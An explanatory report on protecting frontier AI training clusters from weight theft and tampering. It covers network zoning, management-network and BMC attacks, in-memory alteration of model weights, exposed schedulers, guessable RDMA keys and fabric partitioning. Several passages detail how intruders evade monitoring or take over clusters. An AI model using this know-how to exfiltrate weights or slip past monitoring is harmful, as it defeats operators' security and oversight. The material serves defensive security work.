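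NIST's public draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) set out who may enter each zone. All authorised users may enter the access zone. Only administrators may log in to the management and data storage zones, and users reach their files through an interface such as a mounted file system. In the computing zone, users may reach only the servers the scheduler has assigned to them. Administrators with full privileges should not run ordinary jobs from the same account, and a privilege in one zone may not carry over automatically to another.

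Two of the adapted controls deal directly with traffic inside the cluster. AC-4, the catalogue's rule on information flow, requires operators to decide which information may move within and between systems and to enforce that decision. CA-9, its rule on internal connections, requires them to authorise each connection, document its purpose and security requirements, end it under stated conditions and review whether they still need it. The draft added guidance to AC-4 and explanation to CA-9, both for all four zones. It left SC-7, the catalogue's main rule on boundary protection, unchanged. It also included comments on encrypting internal traffic and stored data.

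AC-4 and CA-9 are useful mainly because they require someone to write a list like the table above and keep it current. Exceptions, such as a port an engineer opened for one debugging session and forgot to close, tend to pile up in a cluster that changes every week.

If every server in the reference cluster produced 1 MB of logs per second, the total would be about 177 TB a day, more than the size of twelve full checkpoints. The draft recommended removing duplicates and logging in most detail in the management zone, then the access zone, and least in the storage and computing zones. It also warned that servers without disks have nowhere to keep their logs if the central collector fails. This order makes sense for catching intruders on their way in, but leaves few records of an insider who misuses a training job.

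A company with valuable weights should probably treat these rules as a minimum, because the theft of a frontier model may well do more than moderate harm. The draft also suggested that systems with several tenants may need their own additional rules.

### Importing a dataset

Suppose an engineer wants to bring 500 TB of licensed video into the cluster. A transfer node in the access zone starts the download from the supplier's address, so the supplier needs no account on the cluster and can't open a connection to it. The computing servers never contact the supplier. The transfer node writes the files to a holding area that training jobs can't read. A separate program compares each file's hash, a short value computed from its contents, with the supplier's signed list. If the hashes match and the files pass a malware scan, the program copies them to the training area, where jobs can read but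 not change them.

This procedure stops a supplier, or someone posing as one, from reaching the training servers directly. It also catches files altered in transit. It doesn't catch data that was already harmful when the supplier signed it, because the hashes will still match.

Transfer nodes often have no conventional firewall in front of them. Guo and colleagues explain that operators use an arrangement called a Science DMZ instead, because firewalls slow large transfers. This is a small, separate part of the network for transfer nodes only, protected by access control lists and close monitoring. Firewalls cope well with thousands of small connections but sometimes drop packets from a very fast one, and TCP reacts to a lost packet by slowing down. In the classic version of TCP, one connection can reach a speed of roughly

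1.22 × P / (T × √p)

where P is the packet size, T the time for a packet to reach the other end and a reply to return, and p the fraction of packets lost. With 9,000-byte packets, a 50-millisecond round trip and one packet lost in 10,000, the limit is about 22 MB per second, however fast the line. At that speed the video would take almost nine months to arrive, compared with 11 hours at a full 100 Gb/s. Newer versions of TCP tolerate losses much better, and transfer programs open many connections at once, so real delays are far shorter. They are still long enough that operators prefer to remove the firewall.

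Importing data doesn't slow training as long as the data arrives before the job needs it, so transfer nodes are a good place for time-consuming checks. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security sites also limit the speed of their gateways.

### An administrator's login

To restart a faulty server through its BMC, an administrator first logs in from an office laptop to a bastion host, a heavily protected server whose only purpose is to let administrators into the management network. The bastion host requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, and records the session. The administrator then logs in to a management server, which holds the BMC credentials, and uses it to restart the machine. This way, the administrator can restart the server without connecting the laptop to the BMC or seeing the BMC's password.

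In the earlier of NIST's two guides, Guo and colleagues describe administrators commonly reaching the bastion either through the public login hosts or through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection with its own login. The later NIST draft recommended keeping administrators' paths entirely separate from users' paths, for example with separate networks or VLANs. The stricter rule is better because users run their own programs on login hosts, and a user who gains full control of one could take over the session of any administrator who passes through it.

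A bastion does little against an administrator who is malicious or whose laptop an attacker controls during a valid session. Recording sessions helps to reconstruct what happened, and requiring a second person to approve dangerous commands can prevent some of the damage. Neither measure affects training speed, although they can delay repairs. If approval took five minutes and the whole cluster waited, the 16,384 accelerators would lose about 1,365 accelerator-hours each time, so routine restarts should not require approval.

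### Inspecting a copy of the traffic

Operators who don't want a firewall in the path of the traffic can inspect a copy instead. With port mirroring, a switch copies the packets on chosen ports to a separate analysis machine. An optical tap splits the light in a fibre and sends part of it to the analysis machine. In both cases the original traffic continues at full speed, without waiting for the inspection to finish.

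Because no traffic waits for inspection, the analyser detects a theft only while it is happening or afterwards. On a 100 Gb/s gateway, the reference model's 2 TB of weights would take 160 seconds to leave. If the analyser detected the transfer within 10 seconds and signalled the gateway to cut the connection, 125 GB would already be outside, about 6% of the weights. That is much better than losing the whole model, but a 1 MB file of training code would leave in less than a tenth of a millisecond, long before any alarm.

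Operators also have to choose which traffic to copy. A switch with 64 ports of 400 Gb/s can receive 25.6 Tb/s, but a single port for the copies carries only 1.6% of that, and the switch discards any copies that exceed the port's capacity. Copying all traffic on the training fabric is therefore impractical. Copying makes most sense at gateways and on the management network, where volumes are lower. Elsewhere, operators can collect flow records, which list the machines that communicated, when they did so, and how much data they sent. These records omit the content of the traffic but would still show, for instance, that a computing server had contacted a BMC.

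Encryption hides the content of traffic from the analyser as well as from an attacker, so the analyser can use only addresses, sizes and timing unless the operator decrypts the traffic at the gateway. The copied traffic is also sensitive, since it may contain passwords or parts of a dataset. Anyone who controls a switch can turn off its mirroring or redirect the copies to their own machine. An optical tap has no settings to change remotely, so it is safer if the operator is worried that the switch could be compromised.

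### What an attacker gains from the management network

Every boundary described so far depends on reconfigurable devices, so an attacker who gains control of the management network can change the boundaries instead of breaking through them. For example, an attacker can use a BMC to restart a server from a different operating system that lacks the owner's security software. The other machines may still accept that server as a legitimate member of the cluster and give it training data and weights.

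Other management systems give access to many machines at once. The software that configures switches can move a port between VLANs or delete an access control list. A fabric manager, which sets routes in the training fabric, can allow communication between two groups of accelerators that the operator meant to keep apart. A provisioning server supplies operating system images, so one altered image could reach all 2,048 servers as they restart. The scheduler launches programs on any server as any user, and Guo and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes over such a process may gain its privileges. They add that, in some configurations, full control of one computing server gives full control of every machine in the cluster.

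For example, servers running Slurm, a scheduler that many clusters use, usually authenticate messages to one another with a shared secret key. Someone with full control of one server can read the key and forge a request from any user, including an administrator.

Several independent groups have found weaknesses in BMCs. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware from data centres and working attacks for nine of them. At a security conference in August 2026, runZero, which sells network-scanning software, disclosed more than a dozen further flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. According to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, runZero's scans also found 86,000 BMCs that anyone could reach from the internet. That figure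 covers all kinds of organisations, so it is weak evidence about large AI clusters, whose operators presumably take more care. The flaws themselves are more worrying, because they affect the same brands of server that AI companies buy.

### Protecting the management network

The first defence is a separate set of switches for the management network. BMCs send very little data, so inexpensive switches are enough. It would take 43 switches with 48 ports each to connect all 2,048 BMCs in the reference cluster. The switches should let each BMC communicate with the management servers but not with other BMCs. This rule blocks about 2.1 million possible connections between BMCs and prevents an attacker who takes over one BMC from using it to attack the others directly.

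Separate switches don't isolate the management network if a BMC can also be reached another way. Some BMCs can share the server's ordinary network port, and some switch to it automatically when their own port has no cable. Most also have a connection to the server's operating system across the main board, which lets an administrator change the BMC's settings without using a network. A training job that gains full control of the server could use this connection too. To keep jobs off the management network, operators have to disable port sharing, restrict the main-board connection, and check that firmware updates haven't reversed either change.

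Each BMC and switch should also have its own password or certificate. If they all share one, an attacker who extracts it from a single discarded server can log in to the whole cluster. With separate credentials, the central store that holds them becomes the most valuable target, so it needs stricter protection than the machines themselves. Separate credentials also don't protect against flaws that let an attacker bypass the login.

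Signed firmware limits what an attacker can install, because the device refuses any version without the manufacturer's valid signature. Without this check, malicious code can remain in a rented server's BMC when the server passes to the next customer, as in the Cloudborne attack that the security company Eclypsium described in 2019. The protection fails if the checking code has a flaw, or if the device accepts an old signed version with known vulnerabilities. Operators who rent out whole servers should therefore reinstall the firmware between customers.

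Firmware updates interrupt training because the server usually has to restart. If the operator updated the whole reference cluster at once and this took 20 minutes, the job would lose about 5,500 accelerator-hours. Monthly updates would take up 0.05% of the cluster's time, which is too little to justify postponing an important one.

Attestation lets other machines check what a server has loaded. As the server starts, a protected chip receives a hash of each piece of firmware and software before that piece runs. The chip combines the hashes and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. A verification server compares the result with a list of approved versions, and allows the server to receive jobs or the keys to stored data only if it matches. This would detect a server that an attacker had restarted from an unapproved system. The BMC needs a similar check, because checking the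 main processor's software doesn't necessarily cover the BMC's firmware.

Attestation makes each start a little longer but adds no time to a normal training step. Operators can avoid most of the delay by checking spare servers in advance, so that a replacement is ready when a server fails.

### The Eclypsium–Nvidia demonstration

Attestation records what a server loaded, but an attacker may change it afterwards. Nvidia and Eclypsium demonstrated this problem in October 2026. According to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), they wanted to show how compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without conventional security controls detecting it. In one example, researchers altered a model's weights, which changed its answers. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes these answers as faulty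 and dangerous.

The companies call the difference between the approved model and the one running an "integrity gap". International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes their explanation that a component with enough privileges can alter weights in memory after the normal checks. The same access during training would arguably be worse, because the cluster would save the altered weights in its next checkpoint, and a signature on that checkpoint would confirm only that the cluster had written it.

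The demonstration used a model that was answering questions, and it is better evidence about privileged infrastructure in general than about BMCs. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. An attacker must first gain access to the host, so the result concerns how much damage an intruder could do rather than how likely an intrusion is.

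Eclypsium also has a commercial interest in the subject. In a press release, Eclypsium (2025) advertised its continuous monitoring of AI data centres and announced that it had joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups. The basic claim is still plausible without trusting either company, since software with full control of a machine can generally change that machine's memory. That doesn't show whether Eclypsium's product would detect such a change, so an operator should ask for independent tests before buying it.

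### Intrusions through exposed schedulers

Attackers have already used schedulers to get into clusters. In 2018 the security company RedLock reported that Tesla had left its console for Kubernetes, a widely used program for scheduling and running software on clusters, open to the internet without a password. Intruders used Tesla's machines to mine cryptocurrency and gained access to credentials for the company's cloud storage, which held vehicle data.

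A larger campaign targeted Ray, an open-source program that distributes AI work across many machines. The security company Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had been finding Ray clusters on the internet since September 2023. Ray's interface for submitting jobs required no password by default, so the attackers could submit their own. They collected passwords and cloud keys and used the clusters' accelerators to mine cryptocurrency. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability because it had designed Ray to run only inside a controlled network.

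Anyscale's position is defensible as a design choice, but it leaves the network boundary as the only protection. If an operator opens one port by mistake, strangers can run code on every machine that Ray controls. Guo and colleagues recommend the same boundary, which allows only machines inside the cluster to contact the scheduler. The scheduler should also authenticate every submission, so that a mistake in the network settings doesn't immediately lead to an intrusion.

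Neither case involved a frontier training run, and mining is easy to notice because it occupies the machines. An intruder who wanted to copy weights or alter a training job could submit a job that looked like any other. The scheduler would give that job legitimate access to the training fabric, where zone boundaries don't separate it from other jobs.

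## How RDMA controls access to memory

Most traffic on the training fabric uses RDMA, which bypasses the operating system, so the network cards have to check whether each transfer is allowed. They do this by comparing a few numbers in each packet with tables that software filled in when the job started.

### An RDMA write step by step

Suppose a worker process on server A has to write a piece of the gradients into accelerator memory on server B.

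1. The process on B creates a protection domain, a group that determines which connections may reach which areas of memory.
2. It registers the receiving buffer in that domain. The driver fixes the buffer in place so that the operating system can't move it, and tells the card its address range and whether others may read or write it. The process gets back a 32-bit number called the remote key.
3. Each process creates a queue pair, the card's end of a connection, with one queue for sending and one for receiving. The card gives each queue pair a 24-bit number.
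4. The processes exchange their queue pair numbers, and B's process also sends the buffer's address and remote key. Many programs use an ordinary TCP connection for this.
5. A's process puts a write request in its queue and alerts its card. The card reads the gradients from memory and sends them in packets that contain B's queue pair number and a sequence number. The request also includes the remote key and the destination address.
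6. B's card checks these numbers and copies the gradients into the accelerator's memory. B's main processor does nothing.

Registering accelerator memory requires an extra driver module. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (Zhu, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) describes this module for Nvidia's accelerators. Once the memory is registered, the network card handles it like any other registered buffer.

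RDMA uses the operating system only for set-up. *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the servers tested, creating a queue pair took about 240 microseconds and registering memory took 18 to 23 microseconds. After that, a process can send any number of requests without a system call, which is a program's request to the operating system. Avoiding these calls makes RDMA fast, but it also means the operating system can't stop a transfer it would have refused.

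### What the network card checks

According to *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger et al., 2022), the receiving card first verifies the packet's checksums and looks for an open connection with the right sender address and queue pair number. It then compares the packet's sequence number with the expected one. For a direct read or write, it also checks whether that queue pair may use the remote key for the requested memory. If a request fails a check, the card discards it without notifying the receiving program, according to *Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu et al., 2022).

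| Question | Ordinary TCP connection | RDMA write |
|---|---|---|
| Does the packet belong to an open connection? | The operating system checks addresses and port numbers | The card checks the sender's address and the queue pair number |
| Is it the next packet in order? | The operating system checks a 32-bit sequence number | The card checks a 24-bit sequence number |
| May the sender reach this memory? | The sender can't choose a memory address | The card checks the key, protection domain, permissions and address range |
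| Which program sent it? | The sender's operating system keeps programs out of one another's connections | No check: the packet doesn't identify the sending queue pair |
| Do local rules allow this traffic? | A firewall on the server can block it | No check by the server's firewall |
| Is there a record? | The firewall and the program can log it | None on the receiving server by default |

The design lets anyone with a valid key and address read or write the memory. Zhu and colleagues consider this suitable for trusted scientific clusters but risky in public clouds, where a leaked key could let one tenant read or corrupt another's data. Nvidia's security guidelines for InfiniBand describe the keys as access tokens that play no part in cryptography. The check is built into the card's silicon, and even someone with full control of the server can't switch it off. However, this doesn't protect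 the key, which crosses the network unencrypted.

The assumption is often acceptable within one training job, because workers already have legitimate access to one another's buffers and a compromised worker can send false gradients without breaking any rule. The danger is greater when another tenant's job, or an intruder on a different server, can reach the same cards.

### How hard the identifiers are to guess

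An attacker who can't read the traffic has to guess the numbers. In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) showed that this was much easier than the length of the numbers suggests, and exploited weaknesses they found to inject packets and gain unauthorised access to memory. Taranov and Rothenberger list ten weaknesses with their published test code. Several involve predictable numbers, and one is putting every queue pair in the same protection domain.

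Xing and colleagues summarise the findings for cards from Broadcom and Mellanox (now part of Nvidia). The cards numbered their queue pairs consecutively. Broadcom's cards generated each new remote key by adding a fixed amount to the last one, and other keys had little randomness. Many open-source programs also started their sequence numbers at a fixed value. Even a random starting value would give limited protection, because the cards are fast enough for an attacker to try all 16.8 million values in seconds.

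A properly random remote key would be much harder to guess. It has 4.3 billion possible values, and a wrong guess can force the attacker to reconnect, which took about 7 milliseconds on Xing and colleagues' machines. At that rate, an attacker using one connection at a time would need 175 days on average to find a particular key. With a hundred connections, it would take less than two days, so random keys work best combined with a limit on failed attempts.

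The weaknesses were still there a year later, when Taranov and colleagues tested 31 cards of five models, including Nvidia's ConnectX-6 Dx, for *NeVerMore*. They found predictable queue pair numbers on every card, and found that an ordinary user could send packets into another user's connection on the same card. IPsec, a standard way to encrypt network traffic, didn't prevent this because it protected traffic between two cards with the same keys for both users.

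Vendors have published few changes that address these findings directly. Nvidia's *Changes and New Features History* lists an option that lets the remote side cancel a key, so that software can change a buffer's key frequently. This shortens the useful life of a stolen key but doesn't make the next key harder to predict. The *NeVerMore* tests didn't include the 400 Gb/s cards that a cluster like the reference one would use, so the results may not apply to those cards. An operator can check fairly easily by creating several thousand keys and queue pairs, restarting the server, creating them again and looking for patterns.

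### Protection domains, registrations and virtual functions

The simplest defence for a large training cluster is to give each server to one job at a time. Users then can't share a network card, which rules out the local attack in *NeVerMore*. However, some accelerators sit idle when a job doesn't fill its last server. Stopping an attacker on another server requires other measures, such as partitions in the fabric.

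Where programs share a card, each tenant should have its own protection domains, so that a key from one domain fails on a queue pair from another. This adds no check to the transfer, because the card compares the domains anyway. Separate domains don't help if the attacker can send packets into the victim's own connection, where the key is valid. A buffer that several domains need must be registered in each one, and the extra registrations take up some of the card's small internal memory.

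Registering less memory for less time limits what a stolen key can reach and how long it works. A worker can register only the buffer that receives gradients, for example, instead of all the memory it might ever use. If each accelerator in the reference cluster registered a new buffer for each of the 254 rounds in the gradient exchange, at 20 microseconds each, the 620-millisecond exchange would take about 5 milliseconds (0.8%) longer. Sending the new keys would add roughly another millisecond. The real delay could be higher, since the operating system needs longer to fix a large buffer in place. A 10-kilobyte message takes 4.2 microseconds to transfer, so registering a new buffer for it would take several times as long as sending it. A reasonable compromise is to register only the buffers a job needs when it starts and cancel the keys when it ends.

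A memory window can limit access even more narrowly, by opening part of a registered buffer to a single queue pair. Xing and colleagues found that none of the 13 publicly available RDMA systems they examined used memory windows. One type of window also has a weakness, which is that software can vary only 8 of the key's 32 bits, giving 256 possible values. The InfiniBand specification reserves the other 24 bits for an index, as Kovalyov (2019) notes in *IB/mlx5*, a correction to Linux's driver for Mellanox cards.

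An input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which parts of a server's memory a device can access. It can stop a faulty or compromised card from reading memory not assigned to it. Someone with a valid key can still reach registered buffers, because the card is supposed to have access to them. How much the IOMMU slows transfers depends on how often it has to look up an address it hasn't recently used, and on whether it forces traffic between the card and the accelerator to take a longer route. Zhu and colleagues warn about weak IOMMU enforcement, but their tests compare RDMA with TCP and don't measure this slowdown. To measure it, an operator would have to run the training job with the IOMMU on and off.

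Virtual functions make one physical card appear to the server as several. Each tenant gets its own function, and the IOMMU can confine each function to that tenant's memory. *NeVerMore* assumed for its local attack that users weren't separated this way. Wang and colleagues point out that a card supports only a limited number of functions, and that these functions still share the card's internal memory. One tenant can therefore slow another even if it can't read the other's data.

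### sRDMA and Bedrock

None of these settings proves who sent a packet. *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of RDMA that adds this proof. The application gives each connection a secret key, and the sending card uses it to compute a short authentication code for the packet's header or the whole packet. The receiving card recomputes the code before it touches memory, and discards the packet if the codes differ. The cards can also encrypt the contents.

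An attacker could still record a valid packet and send it again later. Ordinary 24-bit sequence numbers don't prevent this, because a card that sends 200 million messages per second uses all the values in about 80 milliseconds and then repeats them. sRDMA keeps a 64-bit counter at both ends but sends only the last 24 bits, from which the receiver can work out the rest.

Storing a secret key for every connection uses memory on the card. sRDMA can instead store one key per protection domain and derive the others from it when needed. For 1,000 connections, the keys and counters then take about 10 KB, compared with 32 KB for IPsec. The extra header is 16 bytes, or 0.4% of a packet with 4,096 bytes of data.

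The sRDMA prototype ran on Broadcom's Stingray PS225, a programmable network card with eight Arm processor cores and hardware for encryption. Its speed is a poor guide to performance on a modern training fabric, where the card would need dedicated circuits to keep up with 400 Gb/s. Taranov and colleagues note in *NeVerMore* that sRDMA also doesn't address congestion control. RDMA cards slow down when they receive a congestion notice, and in that paper forged notices cut a test connection from 2.7 GB per second to almost nothing.

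Bedrock puts the checks in a programmable switch, so the card doesn't have to change. The switch stores which server is attached to each port, so it can discard packets sent with another server's address. For programs on the same server, a small monitor in the operating system records which process owns each queue pair, and the switch uses this information to stop them from using one another's connections. The switch can also limit each connection to certain memory addresses and send a record of requests to a separate machine, which restores some of the logging that RDMA bypasses.

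Xing and colleagues tested Bedrock on an Intel Tofino switch with 32 ports of 100 Gb/s, connected to servers with 25 Gb/s Mellanox cards. Bedrock blocked the forged and unauthorised requests in their tests, and they could use its records to trace data theft afterwards. Opening a connection took 1% longer. In a standard database benchmark, requests took 3.2% longer on average and throughput fell by 1.0%. Those requests were at most 4 KB and took microseconds, so the delay would matter even less for the reference cluster's 122 MB pieces of gradient.

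The same checks performed less predictably on a programmable network card. Throughput fell by up to 53%, compared with 3.2% on the switch, and latency varied by up to 12 microseconds. On the switch, however, the memory rules alone used over two-thirds of the specialised lookup memory. Bedrock also assumes that nobody has compromised the network, and it can't work with encryption that hides RDMA headers, which it has to read. Intel stopped developing new Tofino chips in 2023, so an operator who wanted Bedrock today would probably have to rebuild it for another switch.

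### MTRDMA and shared cards

A tenant can slow down others without guessing any keys. Network cards keep the details of active connections and registered memory in a small internal cache, about 2 MB on Nvidia's ConnectX-6. If one tenant fills it, the card has to repeatedly fetch the other tenants' details from the server's main memory.

Wang and colleagues measured this with two directly connected servers and a 100 Gb/s link. One tenant with four queue pairs sustained 91.5 Gb/s. When a second tenant opened 100 queue pairs and sent small messages, the first tenant's speed fell to 5.0 Gb/s, although the link had plenty of spare capacity. In a training step with 8 seconds of computation and 4 of communication, a slowdown like this would stretch the communication to 73 seconds, and every other worker would have to wait.

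MTRDMA sets a quota for each tenant on queue pairs and memory registrations. A small library intercepts requests for new ones and refuses those above the limit, but it doesn't intercept the data transfers themselves. In the same test, the first tenant lost only 0.08% of its speed. When the second tenant registered 16,384 small areas of memory instead, the first tenant's loss fell from 76.3% to 0.1%. Creating a queue pair took 36 microseconds longer, so a worker that opens 1,000 of them would start 36 milliseconds later. The system worked with 256 tenants at once, though on only one type of card.

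The library runs inside the tenant's process, so a determined tenant can bypass it. Wang and colleagues therefore call it a way to contain resource use rather than a security boundary. They back it up with a Linux feature that caps the number of RDMA objects a group of processes may create. The cap alone is too crude because it counts queue pairs and memory registrations together. A limit of 20 objects contained the attack but left a legitimate database with 13 registrations when it needed 1,000. MTRDMA is useful for clusters that share cards between mostly cooperative teams. It does not protect remote keys, and a cluster that gives whole servers to one job has little need for it.

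### Why container policies don't govern RDMA

Many operators run jobs in containers, which package a program with the software it depends on and give it an isolated view of the operating system. Each container normally has its own network namespace, a separate set of network devices, addresses and routes. In Kubernetes, an administrator can write a network policy that stops one team's containers from contacting another's. The operating system enforces this policy on the packets it handles.

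RDMA packets never pass through that point. A container gets access to the card through a device file. Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* that on HPE's Slingshot network, this file lies outside Linux's network namespaces and routing tables. A policy that blocks traffic between two teams would stop their TCP connections, but not their RDMA transfers if both have the device file. The policy might still block the TCP exchange in which programs usually share their keys, but that isn't reliable protection, because a program can create its end of an RDMA connection without sending any messages, using numbers it obtained some other way.

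Slingshot's driver checks the identity of the user who asks for a connection, but someone with administrator rights inside a container can take on any identity there. Checking identities outside the container doesn't help with Kubernetes, which runs all containers as the same user. Friese and colleagues instead changed the driver to check the container's network namespace, which a program inside the container can't alter.

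The driver makes this check only when a program creates its end of a connection. If an administrator later withdraws permission, existing connections keep working until someone stops the process or removes them from the card. Operators should therefore give the device file only to containers that need RDMA, and end a job's processes when they revoke its access. They also need rules in the network cards and switches to control which of those containers can reach one another.

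## Separating jobs and tenants on the training fabric

RDMA's checks protect memory only after a packet has reached the receiving card. To stop other tenants' packets earlier, operators divide the training fabric into partitions, which are sets of ports that can communicate only with one another. Cloud providers usually give each customer a separate partition. A company that owns its cluster can give each job its own, so an intruder who takes over a small experiment can't reach the servers training the main model. A partition doesn't protect a job's workers from one another, because they all have to share it.

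### InfiniBand partitions

In an InfiniBand network, a central program called the subnet manager assigns the partitions. It finds every card and switch, gives each port an address, works out the routes and writes the resulting tables into the devices. Servers can't choose their own partitions. Nvidia's *Security in InfiniBand* explains that a program opening a connection can only pick an entry from the table the subnet manager wrote into the server's card.

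Every data packet contains a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen of the bits identify the partition, which in theory allows about 32,000 partitions, according to O'Reilly's *Partition Key (P_Key)*. The remaining bit marks the sender as a full or limited member. Full members can communicate with every member of the partition, but limited members can communicate only with full members.

Limited membership is useful for shared services. Every port belongs to a default partition, in which the subnet manager is a full member. If the servers are only limited members there, they can all reach the subnet manager but not one another. Each tenant's servers are also full members of that tenant's own partition, which they use for training.

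If a packet's partition key has no match in the receiving card's table, the card drops the packet. RDMAmojo (2014), a website about RDMA programming, notes that the card does this silently, although some cards count the dropped packets. The sender keeps retrying until it gives up, so a wrong key can look much like a broken cable.

Switches can check the keys too, but Nvidia describes this as optional. Oracle, whose cloud customers get full control of the servers they rent, uses both checks. Its switches check the key when a packet arrives from a server and again before the packet leaves a port, and they alert the subnet manager when they drop a packet. The checks shouldn't noticeably slow training, because InfiniBand packets contain a partition key anyway, but Oracle doesn't report a measurement.

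Partition keys are labels rather than secrets, and they don't encrypt anything, so someone who taps a cable can read the traffic of every partition that uses it. According to Nvidia's manual, if the subnet manager can't find or read its partition file, it makes every port a full member of the default partition. All tenants could then communicate with each other. Their jobs might still run normally, so operators need an alarm for this condition.

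### Management keys and false identities

Partition rules don't apply to the packets that configure the network. Without another defence, a tenant could pose as the subnet manager and rewrite the tables. InfiniBand therefore gives each device a 64-bit management key, and the device refuses any change sent without it. Oracle uses a different key for every card and switch and replaces them all daily. Nvidia's *Practical Guidelines* also recommends daily replacement and allows intervals as short as 10 minutes.

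The protection can lapse when the subnet manager fails. A device that receives a wrong key reports it and waits for the subnet manager to respond. If it gets no response within a set period (Nvidia recommends 60 seconds), the device stops requiring the key so that a new subnet manager can take over. An attacker could exploit this by sending a wrong key during an outage. Operators can make the period infinite, which makes recovery harder, or keep a standby subnet manager ready.

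A better defence is to stop ordinary servers from sending management packets. Newer Nvidia cards have a firmware setting for this. Oracle turns the setting on before handing over a server and locks it with a private key, so that a customer with full control of the operating system (root) can't turn it off.

Partitioning also depends on identifying each card correctly, because the subnet manager assigns partitions by the card's globally unique identifier (GUID), a 64-bit hardware number. Oracle found that a customer with root access could change this number, although Nvidia has described faking a GUID as nearly impossible. An attacker could then claim another tenant's identity. The subnet manager would detect the duplicate GUID and might disconnect both cards, which would still interrupt the victim's job.

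Oracle solves this by recording every GUID in the factory and giving the subnet manager a complete map of which card belongs on which switch port. If the wrong GUID appears on a port, the subnet manager disables only that port. Nvidia's guidelines recommend such a map for cards the operator doesn't trust, which fits Oracle's experience better than the claim that faking a GUID is nearly impossible. The map has to change whenever a technician replaces a card or moves a cable, so operators of large clusters need to automate the updates.

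These protections may not already be on. Nvidia concedes that customers underuse them because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet. The company now offers preset security profiles and a program that checks the settings. Oracle's account is a good guide to what a careful operator has to configure, but it doesn't include results from attempted attacks.

### Slingshot's virtual networks

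HPE's Slingshot, which many of the largest supercomputers use, divides its fabric into virtual networks. Each has a virtual network identifier (VNI), a number that the network card adds to every outgoing packet. When enforcement is on, the switches deliver a packet only if both the sending and receiving cards have access to that virtual network. A program can create its end of a connection only if it has permission to use the VNI.

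On a traditional supercomputer, the scheduler can assign a VNI to each job as it starts. Kubernetes can't do this by itself. Friese and colleagues changed Slingshot's driver to check a container's network namespace, and they also built a service that assigns the VNIs. When a user submits a job that needs the training fabric, the service reserves an unused VNI. A plug-in then ties the VNI to each container's namespace before any program in the container starts. If no VNI is available, the container doesn't start. Several jobs can share a VNI if their owner requests this in advance.

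The service waits 30 seconds before it reuses a VNI, because Kubernetes may report that a job has ended while some of its containers are still shutting down and their open connections still work. If another tenant received the same VNI immediately, its containers could exchange packets with the old ones. The plug-in therefore requires every container to stop within those 30 seconds.

Friese and colleagues tested the system on two servers. Bandwidth and latency stayed within 1% of the values without isolation, a difference they attribute to ordinary variation. The median delay before a job started grew by 3.5% when jobs arrived gradually and by 1.6% when 500 arrived at once.

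In *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer for AI research. When they gave one of two containers a different VNI, the two could no longer communicate. They also gave a third container the identifiers of two others and tried to listen to their traffic, but the driver refused to create the connection. This is a useful test of the main check, though Watson and colleagues call it preliminary.

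Small messages took about 3.11 microseconds in Kubernetes, with or without VNI isolation, and 2.22 outside Kubernetes, so the extra 0.89 microseconds came from Kubernetes rather than the VNIs. Large messages still reached the network's full 200 Gb/s. In the reference cluster, an extra 0.89 microseconds in each of the ring's 254 rounds would add 0.23 milliseconds to a 620-millisecond gradient exchange. Neither project measured a training job, so there could still be delays that appear only at scale.

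On Isambard-AI, each isolated container takes one of the three resource pools available to users on a network card, so a card can serve only three such containers at a time. Finished jobs also gradually used up the supply of VNIs, because they kept them until someone deleted the job records. Watson and colleagues now delete the records automatically after a set time.

### Ethernet fabrics

On Ethernet, switches usually separate tenants with virtual routing and forwarding (VRF), which gives each tenant its own routing table. Servers connect to leaf switches, which connect to one another through spine switches. The operator's network software assigns each leaf port to a tenant's table. When a packet arrives on a port, the switch looks up its destination only in that port's table. Other tenants' addresses aren't there, so the switch discards any packet addressed to them.

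A tenant's servers may be on many leaf switches, so the separation has to continue across the spines. *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric*, a design from the network equipment maker Juniper, does this with two standard technologies. With VXLAN (virtual extensible LAN), the first leaf switch wraps each packet in a second packet that includes a number for the tenant's network. The last leaf switch removes the wrapper and uses the number to choose the right routing table. With EVPN (Ethernet virtual private network), the switches exchange information about which addresses belong to each tenant and where to find them.

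VXLAN identifies each network by a 24-bit number, which allows 16.7 million networks, compared with 4,094 VLANs. Engineers also call this number a VNI, but it is unrelated to Slingshot's VNI. In practice, switch memory limits the number of networks, because each switch has to hold the routes and rules of every tenant connected to it.

The wrapper usually adds 50 bytes, or about 1.2% of a packet with 4,096 bytes of data. If every packet had one and the network had no spare capacity, a training step with 8 seconds of computation and 4 seconds of communication, half of which overlaps the computation, would take about 0.5% longer. The slowdown is smaller when the leaf switches add the wrapper, because the links to the servers don't carry it and packets that stay on one leaf switch don't need it.

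VXLAN doesn't authenticate packets. A tenant could send its own VXLAN packets marked with another tenant's number, so the leaf switches have to discard VXLAN packets that come from servers. Access control lists can do this, and they can also restrict traffic within a tenant's network. For example, a list could block logins between training servers by allowing only RDMA, as long as the training software does its set-up over the front-end network.

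Oracle adds a check before any of these rules apply. On its Ethernet training fabrics, a server can't send anything until the switch has authenticated it through a standard called 802.1X. The switch then configures the port for the server's cluster. InfiniBand has no equivalent, which is one reason Oracle needs the map of GUIDs.

Operators sometimes connect two routing tables so that tenants can reach a shared service. Netris' *Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026), a guide from a company that sells network automation, describes this for shared storage on the front-end network. An overly broad route in such a connection could expose one tenant to another. Operators can reasonably forbid these connections on the training fabric, which rarely needs them because accelerators communicate only with others in their job.

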